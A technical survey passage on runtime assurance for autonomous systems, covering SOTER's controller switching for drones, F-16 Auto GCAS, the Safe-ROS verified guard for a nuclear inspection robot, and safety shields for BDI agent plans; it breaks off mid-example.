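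The original design is the Simplex architecture, which de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, credit to Seto and colleagues. Its main advantage is that engineers have to verify only the simple parts. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this verification does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they replace that controller. This suits learned controllers and software from other companies. The drawback is that commands can change abruptly when the system switches controllers. Filters that adjust each command slightly, such as the one that *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes for an F-16, avoid this abrupt change but generally need more computation.

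*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea into a programming framework for robots. The programmer declares a capable controller, a safe controller, a checking interval and two tests, and a compiler generates the decision module. Unlike most earlier systems, SOTER specifies when the capable controller may resume as well as when to switch to the safe one.

### Four conditions for a safe switch

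SOTER uses two sets of states. The drone must never leave the safe set. Inside it is a smaller set, the "safer" set, from which the capable controller may take over again. The decision module runs once every Δ seconds and applies two rules:

- If the capable controller is in charge and the drone could leave the safe set within 2Δ, switch to the safe controller.
- If the safe controller is in charge and the drone is in the safer set, switch back.

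"Could leave" covers every command that the capable controller can issue, however unlikely. The decision module therefore depends only on the range of that controller's outputs, not on how the controller works.

The programmer has to make sure that four conditions hold:

1. Both controllers run at least once every Δ seconds and publish on the same topics, so that either can replace the other.
2. From every state in the safe set, the safe controller keeps the drone in that set for good.
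3. From every state in the safe set, the safe controller eventually brings the drone into the safer set and keeps it there for at least Δ.
4. From every state in the safer set, no command can take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ.

Desai and colleagues prove that the drone then never leaves the safe set. The look-ahead is 2Δ because one interval passes before the next check, and up to one more can pass before the safe controller first acts. The proof does not use the third condition, which only ensures that the capable controller regains control.

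The second condition rules out states that are not yet unsafe but from which an unsafe state can't be avoided, as the fixpoint computation did for the drone's battery. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. Desai and colleagues describe the safe set in their drone study simply as the space without obstacles. For a fast drone, that set satisfies the second condition only if it also takes speed into account.

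A tool works backwards from the obstacles to compute all the states from which some sequence of commands leads to a collision within 2Δ. These states form a zone around each obstacle, and the decision module checks whether the drone is inside one of these zones. Desai and colleagues used existing tools to do this computation and to generate the safe controller.

### A drone flying at a wall

Suppose that a drone flies straight at a wall at its top speed *v* of 10 metres per second, and can accelerate or brake at *a* = 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*) = 10 metres, so at this speed the safe set contains only positions at least 10 metres from the wall. The worst the capable controller can do is to keep flying at top speed, which takes the drone 2Δ*v* closer before the safe controller is certain to act. The decision module therefore switches when

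distance < *v*²/(2*a*) + 2Δ*v*.

With a half-second checking interval, the limit is 20 metres. The table compares this rule with one that looks only one interval ahead, on the assumption that the safe controller always acts as late as the first condition allows.

| Time | Distance before braking | Look-ahead of 2Δ | Look-ahead of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | no switch | no switch |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | switch | no switch |
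| 1 s | 10 m | braking starts, drone stops at the wall | switch |
| 1.5 s | 5 m | | braking starts, drone hits the wall at 7 m/s |

A longer interval forces an earlier switch to the simpler controller. It also delays the return to the capable controller, which might accelerate towards the wall as soon as it regains control. A stationary drone would cover 2*a*Δ² metres while accelerating for 2Δ and need the same distance again to stop, so it has to be at least 4*a*Δ² metres from the wall before the capable controller takes over.

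| Interval Δ | Switch to safe controller below | Return from standstill at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 12 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.15 s | 13 m | 0.45 m |
| 0.5 s | 20 m | 5 m |
| 1 s | 30 m | 20 m |

Desai and colleagues use an interval of 0.15 seconds in their sample program. They leave the choice to the programmer and warn that short intervals can make control pass back and forth more often.

The last column also shows why a safe controller that only brakes is not enough. With an interval of half a second, it might stop the drone 2 metres from the wall. The drone would be safe, but it would never reach the 5 metres required for the return, and the mission would be over. To meet the third condition, the safe controller has to move the drone away from the wall.

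### Time saved and crashes in the drone tests

Desai and colleagues built a surveillance drone that patrols a small city. They assumed that all obstacles were fixed and known in advance, that there was no wind, and that the drone's estimate of its position was accurate within known bounds. One SOTER module protected the flight controls, and another protected the route planner, where the researchers had planted bugs.

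A third module protects the battery. It lands the drone when the remaining charge, minus the most the drone could use in 2Δ, would not be enough to land from its maximum height. The capable controller may resume only above 85 per cent charge, so in practice the drone has to recharge first. This guarantee is weaker than the battery shield's *b* ≥ *d* condition, which brings the drone home.

On a course between four points, the drone took 10 seconds on average with the capable controller alone, but sometimes collided. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 seconds with SOTER. Switching therefore made the flight take 40 per cent longer than with the capable controller alone, but avoided most of the delay of using only the safe one.

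The researchers then simulated 104 hours of flight over about 1,500 kilometres. The capable controller was in control for more than 96 per cent of the time. Safe controllers took control 109 times and, by the researchers' account, avoided a potential failure each time. That figure is an upper limit on crashes avoided, because the decision module responds to the worst the capable controller could do, and some of those flights might have ended safely anyway.

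The drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. Each time, the decision module had switched to the safe controller, but the computer did not run that controller in time. In the wall example, if the safe controller starts 0.2 seconds after the permitted half second, the drone begins braking 8 metres from the wall instead of 10 and hits it at about 4.5 metres per second. The proof remains correct because the first condition requires both controllers to run on schedule, which the ordinary operating system used in the simulation does not guarantee. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes, but they did not test one.

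De Niza and colleagues deal with the same problem by adding a temporal enforcer. Each program gets a fixed amount of processor time per period, and the system reserves a small part of it for a short piece of verified code. If the program has not produced a command when its share runs out, the verified code issues a simple safe one, such as hover. The program's late command, based on old sensor data, may still arrive afterwards, and the developer has to decide whether to discard it.

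The researchers tested this on a small drone inside a virtual fence, with a person steering it by game controller. The guard was the slow component. It checked each command with a general-purpose logic solver, and the researchers could not guarantee how long that would take. When it took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover and kept it inside the fence.

### Several safe controllers on one robot

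Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) adapted the framework to ROS in *SOTER on ROS*. They separated the switching logic from the controllers, so developers can plug in their own. In their first case study, a simulated drone explores a walled area of five by five squares, using a planner that has no information about the walls. If the decision module finds that upcoming waypoints are too close to a wall, the safe controller brings the drone back to the middle.

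Here Δ is a number of waypoints instead of a time. With Δ = 2 the drone keeps further from the walls than with Δ = 1, so a longer look-ahead again means earlier intervention. This check is much simpler than the reachable-set check in the original study, because it covers only the planned waypoints and not everything the drone could do on the way to them.

The second case study has two wheeled robots making deliveries. Each has three monitors with their own safe controllers:

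- If the battery is too low for the next waypoints, the robot drives to its charging station.
- If the plan leads outside the permitted area, the robot skips to its next destination.
- If both robots are heading for the same place, one waits until the other has finished.

When several monitors detect danger at once, the decision module always handles collisions first, then the boundary, then the battery. A robot with a low battery might therefore wait for the other robot while its remaining charge runs out. Desai and colleagues prove that several SOTER modules are safe together if each controls different outputs, but these three all control the same robot's movements. The drone shields avoided such conflicts by combining all the rules before searching for safe commands. Shivakumar and colleagues combined the decisions by hand and planned a systematic method. They report that the decision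 module responded almost instantly, but give no crash counts or mission times.

### Precomputed sets for a patrol that falls behind

A surveillance robot that never hits anything can still fail by neglecting part of its area. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev and Sotiriadis, 2026) gives each part of the map an uncertainty value that falls while the robot observes that part and grows otherwise. The robot must keep every value within its limit.

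The introductory example has two parts, an uncertainty limit of 4, and uncertainty that grows by up to 15 per cent per second in an unobserved part. If the robot is at the edge of the first part and needs three seconds to reach the second, the uncertainty there may have grown by a factor of 1.15³, or about 1.5, by the time it arrives. The robot may therefore arrive too late if the uncertainty is already above 2.6 when it sets off, and an alarm at 4 would be useless.

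The monitor therefore checks whether the robot is in an invariant set, a set of states that the system does not leave once inside. A tool computes this set before the mission by repeatedly removing states, much as a drone shield's winning region is computed. Computing a single set for both parts took 3,319 seconds, while computing separate sets took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds. Nenchev and Sotiriadis prove that checking both separate sets is equivalent to checking the single one if the uncertainties are independent, which they would not be if smoke drifted from one part of a forest to another.

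In a laboratory test, a wheeled robot patrolled a labyrinth divided into ten parts. Each set took about two minutes to compute, and checking all ten took 0.3 milliseconds per step. The monitor gave no false alarms, and when the robot lingered in some parts and neglected two others, the alarm came before either value reached its limit.

The meaning of an alarm is less clear. The published definition requires the robot to stay in the set whatever permitted movement it makes. No useful set can satisfy this indefinitely, because the robot could always avoid one part until the uncertainty there exceeded the limit. The algorithm can also stop after a maximum number of rounds, in which case the set guarantees only that many steps. An alarm then means that a violation is possible soon, but a better patrol could still prevent it. The monitor does not change the patrol, so runtime assurance would also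 need a safe controller that visits the neglected parts in time.

### A switch in service on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 is runtime assurance with a pilot as the capable controller. Its safe controller has a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5g. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started this manoeuvre from its current state. If the predicted path comes too close to the terrain, the system takes over, and it returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

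Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, was calling for a recovery for the third time when Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

One might expect preventing collisions to be the first requirement, but it is the last of three:

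1. Do no harm. The system must not activate during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery.
2. Do not interfere. The system must not activate during landings. The pilot can switch it off or choose smaller safety margins for low flying.
3. Prevent collisions.

This order was chosen because the system cannot save anyone after the pilot has switched it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. To find out when an intervention counts as unnecessary, engineers had pilots fly towards the ground and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they derived the rule that the system may take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground.

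SOTER would take over earlier because it accounts for the worst command the capable controller could give. On a fighter that often flies low, taking over early could interrupt many manoeuvres the pilot has under control. However, the order of the requirements leaves gaps in Auto GCAS's protection. For example, if a sensor fails and the pilot then loses consciousness, Auto GCAS is designed not to act.

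Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Confirming this rate would require counting the aircraft that crashed despite the system as well as those it saved. Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) shows crews maintaining it on F-16s.

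### Faults in the guard itself

Switching controllers does not help if both controllers and the decision module use the same wrong position. A margin can cover the bounded position errors that SOTER allows for, but Auto GCAS must also handle larger faults, such as a failed navigation sensor that could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore runs integrity checks. Hobbs and colleagues describe two common kinds, one that detects when a component stops sending regular signals and one that detects implausible readings.

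The safe controller may also fail to find a safe recovery. A guard that simulates each recovery in advance can handle this by storing the last one that passed the check and following it if no new one is available. The safe controller then needs no proof that it always succeeds, but the simulation and the switch still have to work. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller could do the whole job, since every guard adds parts that can fail.

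LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose limiting the damage a faulty guard can do in light civil aircraft by sending its commands through the certified autopilot. The autopilot permits only normal rates of movement, so a single fault in the guard cannot force the controls to their limits. Over 53 test flights, the researchers recreated real accidents and the system avoided the terrain, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in its software.

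This protection also weakens the recovery. Certified autopilots generally stay below 2g, and a 2g pull-up needs roughly four times as much height as a 5g one at the same speed. Light aircraft need less height because they fly more slowly, but a gentler recovery still has to start earlier, so it is more likely to interrupt a pilot who is in control. LeClair and colleagues' first flight data suggest that having several escape paths may keep such interruptions rare, because the aircraft can turn away from a mountain it could not climb over in time.

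## Safe-ROS: a verified BDI agent that stops an inspection robot

A guard can often keep a slow ground robot safe just by stopping it, unlike an aircraft, which it has to fly out of danger. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a guard that stops a robot used to inspect nuclear sites. The guard is a BDI agent with a single plan, written in a language that lets a model checker examine the agent's decisions.

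The robot in Taylor and Benjumea's *Nuclear Inspection Case Study* has to take high-quality images of specific places in a room with radioactive material, to reduce people's exposure to radiation. It is a Scout Mini, a commercial four-wheel-drive robot with a laser scanner (LiDAR) that measures distances. Standard ROS packages estimate its position and plan its path. One of them, `move_base`, publishes the velocity commands.

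The agent runs outside ROS, in a Java program. Benjumea and colleagues call it a safety instrumented function, a term from nuclear and chemical plants for a device that takes a specific action when a certain condition is met. It stops the robot in four steps:

1. A ROS node reduces the LiDAR's three-dimensional data to a flat scan and publishes it on a topic. Both the navigation software and the agent's Java program subscribe to this topic.
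2. The Java program finds the smallest distance in each scan. If it is below 0.05 metres, the program gives the agent the belief `too_close`.
3. The belief triggers the agent's plan, which publishes the value `true` on a control topic.
4. A Python node called `cmd_vel_interceptor` receives this value. It normally forwards every velocity command from `move_base` unchanged, but now replaces the commands with zero.

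This makes the interceptor a very simple safety filter, with only one possible correction. Like ROSMonitoring's monitors, it covers only the commands that pass through it.

### From "immediately" to "eventually"

The guard enforces one requirement, which Benjumea and colleagues followed from English to code:

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| English | If the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately |
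| FRETish | whenever too_close agilex_agent shall eventually satisfy stopped |
| LTL | G (*too_close* → F *stopped*) |
| Belief property | G (*B too_close* → F *B stopped*), where *B* means "the agent believes" |

FRET, NASA's requirements tool, generated the LTL formula from the FRETish sentence. The agent's whole program, apart from its name, is this plan in the BDI language Gwendolen:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
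```

When the agent acquires the belief `too_close`, it performs the action `stop_moving` and then adds the belief `stopped`.

The distance of 5 cm appears only in the Java program, so the formula does not depend on it. FRET can express deadlines, but the model checker used here supports neither explicit times nor the operator X, so Benjumea and colleagues replaced "immediately" with "eventually". The formula therefore allows a robot to push a barrel for an hour before stopping.

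A runtime monitor never reaches a verdict on a formula of this form, but a model checker can, because it examines every execution of the program.

### What the model checker examined

Model checking usually requires a separate model of the system, which may differ from the real code. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) instead executes the agent program itself on a modified Java virtual machine. When an execution could continue in several ways, for example because a sensor might or might not report an obstacle, AJPF tries each one. BDI agents suit this method because a formula can refer directly to their beliefs and goals. Benjumea and colleagues chose Gwendolen mainly for its support for AJPF, although few people use the language.

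The developer writes a verification environment that replaces the LiDAR data with random beliefs, and AJPF explores every random outcome. The result covers every sequence of beliefs that this environment can generate, however unlikely, but no others.

In the environment that Benjumea and colleagues print and describe, the only random choice is whether to give the agent the belief `stopped`. Neither the environment nor the agent's plan ever adds the belief `too_close`, so the left side of the implication is never true. The property therefore holds in every execution that this environment allows, and it would hold even for an agent with no plans.

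Engineers can detect such an empty proof by using the model checker to test whether the agent never believes `too_close`. If that proof succeeds, AJPF has not examined the plan in any execution. Adding a second random choice, for `too_close`, would solve the problem.

With that change, the property should still hold, because the plan has only two steps. However, the agent adds the belief `stopped` right after sending the stop message, without measuring the robot's speed. If the message were lost, the agent would believe the robot had stopped while it was still driving towards a barrel.

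The plan also never removes this belief, so after the first stop, "eventually believes it has stopped" is already true for every later obstacle, even if the agent ignores that obstacle.

The Java program could instead derive `stopped` from the robot's odometry, its running estimate of its own movement, and withdraw the belief when the robot moves again. But then AJPF could no longer prove the property from the agent's program alone, because the verification environment might never supply `stopped`, which corresponds to motors that ignore the command. The engineers would have to assume that the robot obeys the stop message, and show by other means that it does.

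### Three proofs about the interceptor

The agent's decision has no effect unless the interceptor gives it priority over the planner. Benjumea and colleagues rewrote the core of the Python node in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, a programmer attaches a contract to each method, and the verifier checks that the method fulfils it for all possible inputs. It automatically proved three contracts:

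- When the node starts, no stop is requested.
- When a message arrives on the control topic, the node stores its value, true or false.
- When a velocity command arrives, the node outputs zero if the stored value is true, and otherwise outputs the command unchanged.

These proofs hold for the Dafny model, which leaves out ROS communication. Whether they also hold for the Python node depends on how closely it matches the model.

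The contracts guarantee that a stop request replaces new velocity commands with zero, but they don't cover the current command, as Benjumea and colleagues' summary of the result claims. In the model, the method that stores a stop request has no output, so the interceptor sends the zero only when the next velocity command arrives. If `move_base` publishes ten commands a second, this can take up to 0.1 seconds. If `move_base` has crashed, no further command arrives, and the robot may continue at its last speed unless its motor controller has its own timeout. The interceptor could avoid this by publishing a zero command as soon as it receives the stop request.

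### How a stop ends

The paper contains three descriptions of the stop signal that do not fit together:

- According to the text, the interceptor resumes normal driving when no new stop signals arrive.
- In the Dafny model, only a message with the value `false` ends the stop.
- The agent's Java code, as printed, publishes only `true`.

If the Dafny model is right, the agent can stop the robot but cannot release it, so the first stop ends the mission unless another program sends `false` or someone restarts the interceptor. If the paper's text is right, the interceptor needs a timer or a similar mechanism, and the Dafny proofs do not cover one.

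Releasing the stop after a period without signals would also be risky with this agent. A BDI plan with a trigger like `+too_close` normally runs once, when the agent acquires the belief, rather than continuously while the agent holds it. If a barrel stayed 4 cm away, the agent would therefore send one stop signal and then no more.

| After the robot has stopped | Release after silence | Release only by `false` |
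|---|---|---|
| The barrel stays where it is | The robot may drive on | The robot stays stopped |
| Someone removes the barrel | The robot drives on | The robot stays stopped until a program sends `false` |
| The agent crashes | The robot may drive on | The robot stays stopped |

Which column applies depends on the robot's Python code, which the paper does not include. An older ROS package for pausing a robot, `stop_base`, is clearer on this point. It forwards velocity commands only in an explicit "running" state, and a program has to call a service to change the state.

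Neither column helps if the agent crashes before it has requested a stop. The interceptor starts with no stop requested, so it would forward every command with no working agent to stop the robot. To prevent this, the agent could regularly send an "all clear" message, and the interceptor could stop the robot if one does not arrive. This is one of the integrity checks that Hobbs and colleagues describe for runtime assurance.

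### How often the guard fired

Benjumea and colleagues tested the system first in a simulated nuclear store and then on the real robot in a laboratory. The mission was to visit three inspection points and return to the start.

In the simulation, the robot came too close to walls and objects so often that the researchers had to change the `move_base` settings to keep its paths away from unsafe regions. Even then, the guard fired "multiple times". The researchers give no exact number and report no runs without the guard, so the tests do not show how many collisions it prevented. The stops did help the developers by revealing a problem with the navigation settings.

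In the laboratory, the obstacles were cones and barrels. The researchers moved some away from their mapped positions before the mission and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. The researchers again do not report the number of trials, and they give no measurements of the reaction time or the remaining distance to the obstacle. They also do not report whether the robot continued its mission after a stop, which would have helped clarify the release rule.

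The two sets of tests also took place in different surroundings, so a difference in behaviour could come from the room as well as the robot. A University of Manchester student project proposes simulating the laboratory, which would allow a direct comparison.

### Stopping within five centimetres

The proofs contain no deadline, but the 5 cm threshold implies one. A robot at speed *v* with braking deceleration *a* needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. To avoid a collision, everything between the moment the obstacle comes within 5 cm and the start of braking must therefore take no longer than

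(0.05 − *v*²/(2*a*)) / *v* seconds.

For a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared, this gives:

| Speed | Braking distance | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.25 cm | 0.48 s |
| 0.2 m/s | 1 cm | 0.20 s |
| 0.3 m/s | 2.25 cm | 0.09 s |
| 0.4 m/s | 4 cm | 0.03 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 6.25 cm | none |

A LiDAR that scans ten times a second can take 0.1 seconds to register that the obstacle has crossed the threshold. This delay alone is too long at 0.3 metres per second. The interceptor may then wait up to another 0.1 seconds for the next velocity command. At 0.2 metres per second, the two delays together can use up the whole allowance, leaving no time for the agent to reason or for messages to travel.

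SOTER avoids this problem by intervening at a greater distance when the drone is faster. The same approach would work here. At 0.5 metres per second, with a total delay of 0.2 seconds, the agent would have to react at about 21 cm to stop the robot with 5 cm to spare. Reacting at that distance would make it harder to drive through narrow gaps between barrels.

The distance measurement can also introduce an error. A laser scan normally gives distances from the sensor, not from the edge of the robot. If the sensor is 20 cm behind the front edge, a barrel touching the robot is still 20 cm away in the scan, and the agent would never believe that it was too close unless the Java program corrected for this offset. The printed code compares the smallest reading with 0.05 metres but omits the function that extracts this reading. Since the real robot did stop, its software presumably makes the correction.

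### What the guard shares with the robot

Benjumea and colleagues want the guard and the navigation software to be independent in a final deployment, ideally with separate computers and redundant sensors. In the prototype, both run on the same computer and use the same LiDAR. The researchers say this is because they had limited resources and were building a proof of concept. So far, the two are separate only in software. The agent runs in Java outside ROS, while the navigation packages are written in Python and C++.

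Writing the two systems in different programming languages makes it less likely that they share a bug, but it does not help if both receive the same wrong data. For example, if a pipe on the floor lies below the flat scan, the planner would drive towards it and the agent would not stop the robot.

A fault shared by the planner and the guard can make them fail together much more often. Suppose the planner steers too close to an obstacle in 1 of 100 approaches, and the guard fails in 1 of 100 cases. If these failures are independent, they coincide in 1 of 10,000 approaches. If a LiDAR fault also disables both systems in 1 of 1,000 approaches, combined failures become about 11 times as frequent. Improving the agent's program would then prevent few of these failures, since the LiDAR fault would cause about nine out of ten of them.

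The shared computer is another common weakness. If the navigation software uses too much processing time, the agent may react late, just when the planner is also working with old data. A similar delay caused the crashes of SOTER's simulated drone. Benjumea and colleagues note that their operating system and the Docker containers that hold the software are not verified to functional safety standards. They suggest using a certified operating system or running a verified program directly on the hardware.

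The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. Their guarantee covers only the agent's internal decisions, not perception errors, message delays or inaccurate motors. They also note that stopping can be unsafe, for instance near a hazard, and that regulators or the operators of nuclear sites would have to accept the verification tools. For deadlines, they cite earlier vehicle-platoon work that extracted the agent's code to check real-time properties.

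They concede that a hardware cut-off could do the current guard's job. It would be simpler and easier to separate from the navigation software. They argue for an agent because it could handle more complex responses, and Benjumea, Dennis and Farrell (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Robots*, give returning to a door as an example. The guard could store its own waypoints for the return, but it would also need to determine the robot's position and avoid obstacles, which only the unverified navigation software does at present. A guard with more abilities would therefore need more sensors and software of its own, separate from the robot's.

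Benjumea and colleagues consider a full safety argument necessary, covering safe states, recovery and fault tolerance. The May 2026 *Programme* of EMAS, a workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, includes a tool by Dhaminda Abeywickrama and colleagues that regenerates such arguments whenever a formal specification or its verification result changes. They demonstrate it on a nuclear inspection robot. The tool would help keep a safety argument up to date, but a difference between the Dafny model and the Python node would not trigger an update, because it changes neither the specification nor the proof.

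### Connecting BDI agents to ROS

A BDI agent reasons with beliefs such as `too_close`, while ROS nodes exchange numbers, so any connection has to translate in both directions. Dennis's *ROS-AIL Integration* (2014) describes a separate abstraction engine that sits between the sensors and the agent and communicates with the agent through shared beliefs. The Java program in Safe-ROS plays a similar role. For Jason agents, ROS Index's *jason ros* describes a bridge node that looks up each agent action in a configuration file, sends it to the right topic or service and reports when the action is complete. A second file defines which ROS messages become perceptions.

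Safe-ROS builds on ROS-A, an interface that lets Gwendolen agents publish commands and subscribe to sensor data. According to the UK nuclear robotics programme RAIN Hub, researchers have used ROS-A in simulations of several robots, including the Husky and the Curiosity rover. ROS-A sends its messages over rosbridge, which connects ROS to outside programs. Yang and Holvoet (2022), in *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS*, point out that rosbridge was meant for web applications and may be too slow for this purpose. They also note that nobody had compared the Gwendolen interface with conventional ROS code.

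Delay has long been a problem for BDI robots. In *Implementing Lego Agents Using Jason*, Jensen (2010) programmed Lego robots to follow lines and avoid obstacles. He found that those relying heavily on their sensors had to move quite slowly because the reasoning cycle took so long. Computers are faster now, but a guard with a 5 cm threshold still needs a measured upper limit on the delay, and the Safe-ROS tests do not provide one.

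*An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery* notes that most BDI robots have so far existed only in simulation. Its own robot, Hermes, is physical and uses Jason to navigate the tunnels of Carleton University in Canada.

Developers can also program a robot's decisions in Python instead of a BDI language. Researchers compared Jason agents with an equivalent Python program in ROS on single-robot navigation and on an auction that distributed tasks among several robots. These tests were not enough to draw firm conclusions about fault tolerance, so the researchers added more robots and simulated the failure of a navigation agent. The Jason system detected the failure, cancelled the affected tasks and redistributed the goals among the remaining agents.

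Safe-ROS has no such backup, because it has only one guard agent. A second agent could take over if the first failed, but it would have to detect the failure and react within the fraction of a second that a 5 cm threshold allows.

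## Safety shields for BDI plans: block, undo and retry

In Safe-ROS, a BDI agent guarded the robot's navigation software. A shield can also guard the BDI agent itself. A filter between ROS nodes can reject the agent's commands, but it has no access to the goal behind a command or to other plans for reaching that goal. A shield inside the BDI interpreter can read the goal from the intention stack and find other plans in the plan library, so it can block a step, undo the earlier ones and start a different plan.

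*Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) describes a first version for AgentSpeak, which blocks forbidden steps and leaves the rest to the agent's ordinary failure handling. Their 2023 paper adds the automatic undo and retry, using the rover in the nuclear plant as its example.

### A check that lasts as long as the plan

The developer writes the property as an annotation above a plan. The earlier rover program, extended with radiation readings as in Ferrando and Cardoso's example, looks like this:

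```
@shield1("G(+rad(low))")
+!inspect_site : fast <-
    !check(wp1);
    go(wp2, R2); -rad(R2); +rad(R2);
    go(wp3, R3); -rad(R3); +rad(R3);
    !check(wp3).

+!inspect_site : true <-
    !check(wp1);
    go(wp4, R4); -rad(R4); +rad(R4);
    go(wp3, R3); -rad(R3); +rad(R3);
    !check(wp3).

+!check(W) : true <- scan_barrel(W, Result).
```

The action `go` drives the rover to a waypoint and returns the radiation level there. The plan then stores that level as a belief. When the interpreter chooses the first plan, it creates a monitor for the formula in the annotation. The monitor stays active while the plan and its sub-plans run, and the interpreter removes it when the plan ends.

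Adding "no high radiation" to the context condition instead would not help, because the interpreter tests that condition only once, while the rover is still at waypoint 1. Context conditions are also limited to beliefs, whereas the formula can refer to actions and the order of events.

A maintenance goal also covers a period of time, but it includes plans for restoring a condition. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) defines it by the condition, these plans, and a time after which the agent drops the goal. A reactive maintenance goal starts one of the plans once the condition has failed, and a proactive one starts it when the agent predicts that the condition will fail. In a simulation with a Mars rover that had to recharge between visits, the proactive version used less battery. *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues)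 gives the example of a rescue robot with 30 minutes of battery left, which predicts a drive of at least 15 minutes to its search area and recharges first.

Ferrando and Cardoso stress that a shield only excludes options that would violate the property and adds no know-how. For example, it contains no plan for recharging. If the battery ran low, a shield could end the current plan and start the next one for the same goal, but the robot would reach the charger only if that plan happened to go there.

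Developers can also write the reaction into the plan. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* extends Jason so that a plan can contain rules such as "on high radiation, turn back", which apply only while the agent pursues that plan's goal. These rules have the same lifetime as a shield. However, the developer has to write each reaction by hand, and a reaction starts only after the belief that triggers it has changed.

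### The rules of the shield

A shield is a tuple ⟨*σ*, *φ*, *i*, *ids*⟩, where *σ* is the trace since the plan started, *φ* is the formula, *i* is the intention stack below the plan, and *ids* is a list of plans that the agent has already chosen. In the rules below, *σ* · *e* is the trace with the event *e* added at the end, and *σ* · *e* ⊨ *φ* means that this longer trace does not violate *φ*. A step therefore passes even if the verdict is "not yet known".

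1. The interpreter attaches the shield. If it chooses a plan *p* with the annotation *φ* for an intention *i* that already has a set of shields *S*, then

   ⟨*i*, *S*⟩ becomes ⟨*i*[*p*], *S* ∪ {⟨[ ], *φ*, *i*, [ ]⟩}⟩.

   The plan goes on top of the stack, and a new shield with an empty trace joins those that are already active.
2. It checks each triggering event *e*, such as a new subgoal. A plan counts as relevant only if its trigger matches *e*, *σ* · *e* ⊨ *φ* for every shield in *S*, and the agent has not yet tried the plan at this depth of the stack. If *e* violates any formula, no plan is relevant.
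3. It checks each action *a* before carrying it out. If *σ* · *a* ⊨ *φ* for every shield, the action runs and joins each trace. If *σ* · *a* ⊭ *φ* for even one shield, the action does not run. The interpreter instead creates the event −!*g*, where *g* is the goal of the current plan.
4. It undoes the plan's earlier steps, starting with the last:

   restore(*σ*) = [opposite(*σ*ₙ), …, opposite(*σ*₁)].

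5. It adopts the goal *g* again. The second rule excludes the plan that failed, so the interpreter has to choose a different one.
6. If no untried plan remains, the goal fails and Jason's default failure handling takes over.

The event −!*g* in the third rule is Jason's usual goal-deletion event. In *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, Bordini and Hübner intended it to trigger clean-up before another attempt. The shield generates the clean-up plan automatically.

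Without the list of tried plans, the interpreter would choose the first plan again and the rover would drive back to waypoint 2. Language-model agents have a similar problem. *MENTOR* (2026) tested a guard called AgentSpec on a booking task in which company rules forbade business class. The guard blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent booked no flight. A BDI agent does not need the guard to suggest an alternative if its plan library contains another plan for the goal.

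The second rule uses depth to distinguish a repeated attempt from a plan that calls itself as a subgoal, since the inner call is deeper in the stack. Depth alone is not always enough. The rover's inspection plan calls `!check` for waypoint 1 and later for waypoint 3, at the same depth. If the list still contained the first call, the shield would treat the second as a repeated attempt and exclude the only plan for it. An implementation therefore has to remove a plan from the list once it succeeds.

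### Checks inside the plan

Ferrando and Cardoso did not change Jason's interpreter for their prototype. A separate program rewrites each annotated plan before the agent starts, in a process called instrumentation. A plan with the steps `step1` to `step9` becomes, in simplified form:

```
+!goal : context <-
    add_shield(phi);
    update_shields(step1); step1;
    ...
    update_shields(step9); step9;
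    remove_shield(phi).
```

Each check is now a step of the plan. If a check finds a violation, it fails, and the plan fails before the next step runs. The program also adds a recovery plan that undoes the earlier steps and adopts the goal again. If a requirement changes, the developer only has to change the formula in the annotation.

The prototype also covers two cases that the formal rules miss. In the rules, only a forbidden goal or action leads to the event −!*g*. If the forbidden event is a new belief, such as `+rad(high)`, the interpreter puts it back in the queue and the plan does not fail. The recovery rule applies only if a shield's trace violates its formula, but a blocked action is never added to the trace, so the prototype stores the violation as a separate belief, together with the steps to undo. This keeps the forbidden event out of the trace, where it would make the shield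 block every later step, including the retry.

### The rover at waypoint 2

Suppose radiation is high at waypoint 2 and low everywhere else. The belief `fast` holds, so the interpreter starts with the first plan.

| Step | Check by the shield | Result |
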